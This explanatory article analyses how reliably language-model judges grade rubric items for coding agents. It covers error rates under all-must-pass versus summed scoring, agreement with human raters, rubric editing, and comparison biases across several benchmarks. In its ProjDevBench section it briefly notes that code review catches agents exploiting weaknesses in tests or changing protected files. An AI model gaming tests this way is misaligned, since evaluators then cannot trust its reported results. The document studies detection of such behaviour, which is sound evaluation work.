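Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each item that a submission satisfies, independently of the others. A flawless submission passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so a rule that requires every item to pass rejects it about 40% of the time. If the score is instead the number of items passed, the same submission loses only 10 × 0.05, or half a point out of ten, on average.

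The table shows how often the all-must-pass rule rejects a flawless submission.

| Items wrongly failed | 10 items | 17 items | 30 items | Average loss from a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 16% | 26% | 1% of the points |
| 2% | 18% | 29% | 45% | 2% of the points |
| 5% | 40% | 58% | 79% | 5% of the points |

In exchange, the rule rarely lets bad work through. Suppose a submission actually fails one of ten items, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed items. The submission passes only if the judge wrongly passes that item and correctly passes the other nine, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 3%. Adding up the item scores instead gives the same submission 8.6 points on average, compared with 9.5 for a flawless one.

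Errors are unlikely to be independent. A confusing passage in a submission, for example, could make the judge misread several items. The average error rate is 5% in every row of the next table, but the errors cluster differently. In the middle row, the judge wrongly fails 41% of items on one submission in ten and 1% of items on the rest.

| Errors on ten items | Flawless work rejected, all must pass | Average loss from a sum | Standard deviation of the loss |
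|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Partly clustered | 19% | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| All ten items fail together | 5% | 0.5 points | 2.2 points |

When grading errors cluster in the same submissions, the all-must-pass rule wrongly fails fewer good submissions, because fewer are affected. When item scores are summed instead, clustering doesn't change the average number of points lost to errors, but it makes individual scores less predictable.

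Errors can also cluster on a single item. If an item requires a particular design when others work equally well, every submission that uses another design fails it. Grading more submissions doesn't average this error out. Under the all-must-pass rule, one such item can make a good solution fail the whole task, while under a sum the solution loses only that item's weight.

### Repeating a verdict

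Raghavendra and colleagues had Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers to codebase questions five times each. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983, so randomness is a very small source of error for this judge. Repeated grading does not show whether the verdicts are correct, however.

Because the verdicts are this repeatable, running the same judge several times and taking a vote would also achieve little. All three runs in a majority of three would usually make the same mistake, so the vote would not reduce a 5% error rate to the 0.7% expected if errors were independent between runs.

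Changing the judge has a larger effect. On 1,306 items, agreement (kappa) between pairs of judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI was 0.74 to 0.84. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to keep the judge's version fixed and compare only scores from the same judge.

*SLR-Eval* runs each of three judge models three times and takes the median of the nine verdicts. In 85.8% of cases, all nine verdicts agreed on whether an agent had satisfied an item.

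### Agreement with people on single items

| Study | What people judged | Judge against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 200 rubric items | kappa 0.78–0.88 | not given |
| *SLR-Eval* | 852 rubric items | 89.9%, kappa 0.74 | 89.6%, kappa 0.75 |
| Lu and colleagues | Violations of stated rules | 85.2%, kappa 0.71 | not given |

Opus 4.5 had the highest kappa in the first row, 0.88. Raghavendra and colleagues chose it because it did best of three judges on these same 200 items, so its true agreement may be slightly lower. Opus 4.5 had also written some of the answers.

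A kappa of 0.88 means roughly 94% agreement if chance agreement is about one half. If the judge wrongly failed 6% of satisfied items, independently, a flawless answer graded on ten items would fail 46% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because errors cluster and some of the disagreements may be human mistakes. Still, judging errors could account for a noticeable part of the failures in *SWE Atlas*, where the best agent solved only 43% of tasks. The solve rate dropped from 43% to 29% when an agent had to solve the same task in all three attempts. Judging errors could also explain part of this drop, which Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to inconsistent agents, because the judge can make new mistakes on each attempt. A direct check would compare human and judge verdicts on whole submissions.

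The *SLR-Eval* result is the most informative of the three because it can be compared with human agreement on the same items. Two people independently labelled 28 agents' responses. A single judge verdict matched one of the two people 89.9% of the time, while the two people matched each other 89.6% of the time.

Using a panel of nine verdicts adds little accuracy over using one. The panel's majority verdict matched the human answer on 95.8% of the 763 items where both people agreed. A single verdict's overall agreement was 89.9%, but that includes the other 89 items, where a verdict can match only one of the two people. This implies that a single verdict matched about 94.6% of the agreed items, about one percentage point less than the panel. With around 30 items per task combined in a weighted sum, a single judge would probably have been accurate enough for comparing agents' averages.

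*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build complete programs from written requirements. Tests determine 80% of an agent's score, and code review determines the other 20%. The review checks for violations that tests miss, such as using a forbidden library, changing a protected file, or exploiting a weakness in the tests. Scripts check the explicit rules, and a language model checks the subtler ones. Lu and colleagues compared the model's yes/no verdicts with the majority vote of several people. An error rate of 15% would be serious if a program had to pass every check, but here even a completely wrong review could change the final score by at most 20 points out of 100.

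### Rubrics for patches

People may disagree about a piece of work because they have different requirements in mind. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, tested this at Google with 52 patches for five bugs. An automated repair agent had written the patches, and all of them made the failing test pass. Three researchers each wrote their own rubric for every bug and marked the patches valid or invalid. Their agreement, measured by a multi-rater kappa, was only 0.31. When two of them used the same rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person graded the patches with two different rubrics, kappa between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a valid fix requires.

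For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs, using the bug report and the fix that developers had accepted. The researchers edited 44 of the drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed needless requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the accepted fix would meet. Gemini then used the whole rubric to give a single verdict on each of 115 patches, so the study did not test grading each rubric item separately.

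The error counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge received | Kappa | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 7 of 44 | 29 of 71 |
| Draft rubric | 0.38 | 15 of 44 | 19 of 71 |
| Edited rubric | 0.57 | 3 of 44 | 22 of 71 |

Editing the rubrics removed most of the false rejections, as expected from deleting needless requirements. However, the number of invalid patches the judge accepted rose from 19 to 22. Shi and colleagues credit the editing with stopping the judge from accepting invalid patches, citing a rise in precision from 0.60 to 0.65, but precision rose only because the judge also accepted more valid patches.

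Some of the gain in kappa also came from the test's design. The people who labelled the patches used the edited rubrics, so a judge given those rubrics had an advantage over one given the drafts. The experiment shows that a judge and people agree more when they follow the same written standard, but it gives weaker evidence that the edited standard is the right one.

### What the items leave out

Rubrics detect problems that tests miss. In *SWE Atlas*, each model's work passed the refactoring tests 60 to 80% of the time. The models met the mandatory rubric items about 15 to 40 percentage points less often, frequently because they had added new code without removing the old code. A program with leftover code still runs correctly but is harder to maintain.

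But a failed item doesn't always mean bad work. In the Google study, the judge rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests. In 61% of those rejections, it cited a violated rubric requirement, often about coding style or design. Some of these patches may have fixed the bug, and whether they count as invalid depends on the team's standards.

Human review of the items reduces this problem. For *SWE Atlas*, three experts checked every task, and the developers removed any item that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. An item could stay if only one expert objected, which is a risk when a single bad item can make a whole submission fail. For *SLR-Eval*, language models extracted 1,709 draft items from expert discussions, and researchers changed or removed 24% of them.

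Basing items on a real discussion ensures that experts cared about them, but it also limits the score to what those experts happened to raise. *SLR-Eval* neither rewards nor penalizes a criticism that matches no item, because it may be a good point that the experts missed. All the agents failed the same 35.6% of the items. *SLR-Eval* treats this as a gap in ability, but some of these items may record one of several reasonable design choices, and an agent could hardly have guessed which one.

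The human comparisons in *SWE Atlas* and *SLR-Eval* test whether a judge applies a rubric item correctly. A developer could test whether the items capture quality by comparing total scores with outcomes outside the rubric, such as whether maintainers merge the code or how many bugs users later report.

### Items on which people disagree

A judge can appear to outperform people simply because of how researchers set up the comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three benchmarks where people had rated code summaries, commit messages (short descriptions of a code change) and code readability. The ratings are on scales of 0 to 4 or 1 to 5, but the same problem applies to yes/no ratings.

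Researchers usually compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, then compare that agreement with how well individual people agree with one another. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than one person's rating. To avoid this bias, He and colleagues held out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but suits ordered ratings by several people.

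| Ratings | Judge with the median | People with one another | Held-out person with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, disputed messages only | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge seems to beat people in three of the four rows when compared with the middle column. It leads the held-out person only on disputed messages, and that lead of 0.06 could be chance. When He and colleagues compared GPT-4 directly with individual raters on those messages, GPT-4 still led by a small but statistically significant 0.07.

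Selecting disputed items creates a second distortion. If researchers keep only the code summaries to which three people gave three different ratings, those people are guaranteed to disagree, while the judge's rating plays no part in the selection. On such summaries in Python, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than a held-out person's. To see how much of this came from selection, He and colleagues treated one person as the judge and selected summaries using only the other two people's disagreement. The human judge then led by 0.39, and GPT-4-turbo led by 0.30 on the same summaries. The model's lead is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person does.

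Newer models did not clearly improve on the judges from the original studies, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median better than the original judges did in at most four of nine comparisons. The newer models used prompts that the original researchers had chosen for older models, so better prompts might have helped.

*SLR-Eval* compares single verdicts with single people, so it avoids the advantage of a median. *ProjDevBench* compares its judge with a majority vote and gives no figure for a held-out person, so the judge's kappa of 0.71 could be above or below what a person would achieve. In the Google study, individual raters agreed with the final consensus at an average kappa of 0.76, compared with 0.57 for the judge, but the raters had helped form that consensus.

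The Google judge did much worse on disputed patches. It matched the consensus on 71 of the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start, but on only 19 of the other 34. A developer could reasonably use such a judge for clear cases and have people review the rest, but would first need a way to identify the disputed cases without collecting several human verdicts on each patch.

Most code-review benchmarks that use a language-model judge do not report how well its scores correlate with human ratings, according to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The survey examined 104 papers from 2015 to 2025, 44 of them from the period of large language models. Studies that use human raters often omit how many there were, how experienced they were or how well they agreed. The published agreement figures may therefore come from unusually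 careful projects, and a typical judge could be worse.

### One prompt or one call per item

A developer can grade all the rubric items in one call or each in a separate call. *SWE Atlas* grades each item separately, while the Google judge reads the whole rubric at once. With 17 items and a code change of 20,000 tokens, separate calls process 340,000 tokens of code instead of 20,000, unless the provider can reuse the repeated text. But a single call lets one verdict influence the next, which probably makes errors cluster. With separate calls, the judge can miss context that the items share.

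*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared a single rubric with more complicated methods. The graders gave numerical scores to essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. The single rubric reduced the average distance from experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. Presenting it as a list of items had no consistent advantage, although it may help small models or tasks with many criteria.

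The RAND result is a good reason not to assume that more structure improves grading, but it doesn't settle the question for software. None of the four test sets contained code, and giving an essay a numerical score is different from deciding whether a patch removes an old function. Software rubrics also often have long lists of specific items, and Dev and colleagues think a list may help in that case. In the Google study, the judge's most common mistake was overlooking a requirement, which happened on 10 of the 25 patches it misjudged. Separate calls might prevent some of those mistakes. A developer could find out by grading the same submissions both ways and comparing each set of verdicts with human labels.

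### Yes/no items or graded scales

People agree more in the yes/no studies than in most of the graded ones. Two people reached a kappa of 0.75 on *SLR-Eval*'s items, while nine people who rated readability from 1 to 5 had an alpha of only 0.23. Six people who rated how well commit messages described the change all gave the same score to just 8.5% of the messages. Much of the difference probably comes from the question rather than the scale. Readability is a matter of taste, and people would also disagree if asked "Is this code readable?", whereas *SLR-Eval* uses items that were written and edited so that a reader could check them.

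*ProjDevBench* used both formats, with a judge that gave continuous scores for qualities such as readability and yes/no verdicts for rule violations. Lu and colleagues report a strong correlation with human ratings for the scores and a kappa of 0.71 for the verdicts. These results do not show which format is better, because the two formats were used for different questions. The measures also differ, since a consistently lenient judge can still correlate strongly with human ratings, whereas kappa counts every mismatch.

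Yes/no items give no credit for partial success. The judge prompt in *SWE Atlas* requires a "NO" if an item contains several checks and the work fails any of them. An agent that removes nine of ten outdated functions gets the same verdict as one that removes none. Developers can split such an item into smaller ones, but if the work must pass every item, each extra item adds another chance of a false rejection. A scalar reward model with a criterion in its prompt, such as Themis-RM, would give each item a graded score, but developers would have to choose a passing score before applying that rule.

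### Grading review comments

A judge can also grade code review comments. The older method counts the words a generated comment shares with a human reviewer's comment. Khan and colleagues point out that a comment can score well even if it points to the wrong line, and that a correct warning about a security flaw can score badly because it uses different words. Two good reviewers may also raise different issues about the same change.

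A rubric of known issues avoids the dependence on wording. Khan and colleagues describe SWR-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 real code changes in which a language model checks whether a generated review covers each issue on a verified list. A review gets credit only for issues on the list, so a comment about a real bug missing from it may count as a false alarm and lower the reviewer's precision. *SLR-Eval* avoids that penalty by leaving unmatched comments out of the score, but this also leaves useless comments unpenalized.

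Graded scales can cover qualities that a list of issues does not. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B rate 176,613 review comments from 1 to 10 for clarity, relevance and conciseness. The model wrote its own ideal comment on each code change before rating the real one. They assume that a capable model can replace human raters for this task, and cite earlier work on other tasks. That assumption needs testing for each of the three qualities, because agreement varied so much between criteria in He and colleagues' reanalysis.

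Ben Sghaier and colleagues also used the ratings to measure how much the comments improved after a language model rewrote them. If the judge favours language models' writing style, the rewritten comments would score higher even if they were no more useful to developers. The researchers therefore also gave the original and rewritten comments to a model that revised the code, and measured how closely its revisions matched the developers' own. They report that the rewritten comments led to better revisions. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than a clarity rating. However, a revision can differ from the developer's and still be correct, so running tests on the revised code would be a better check.
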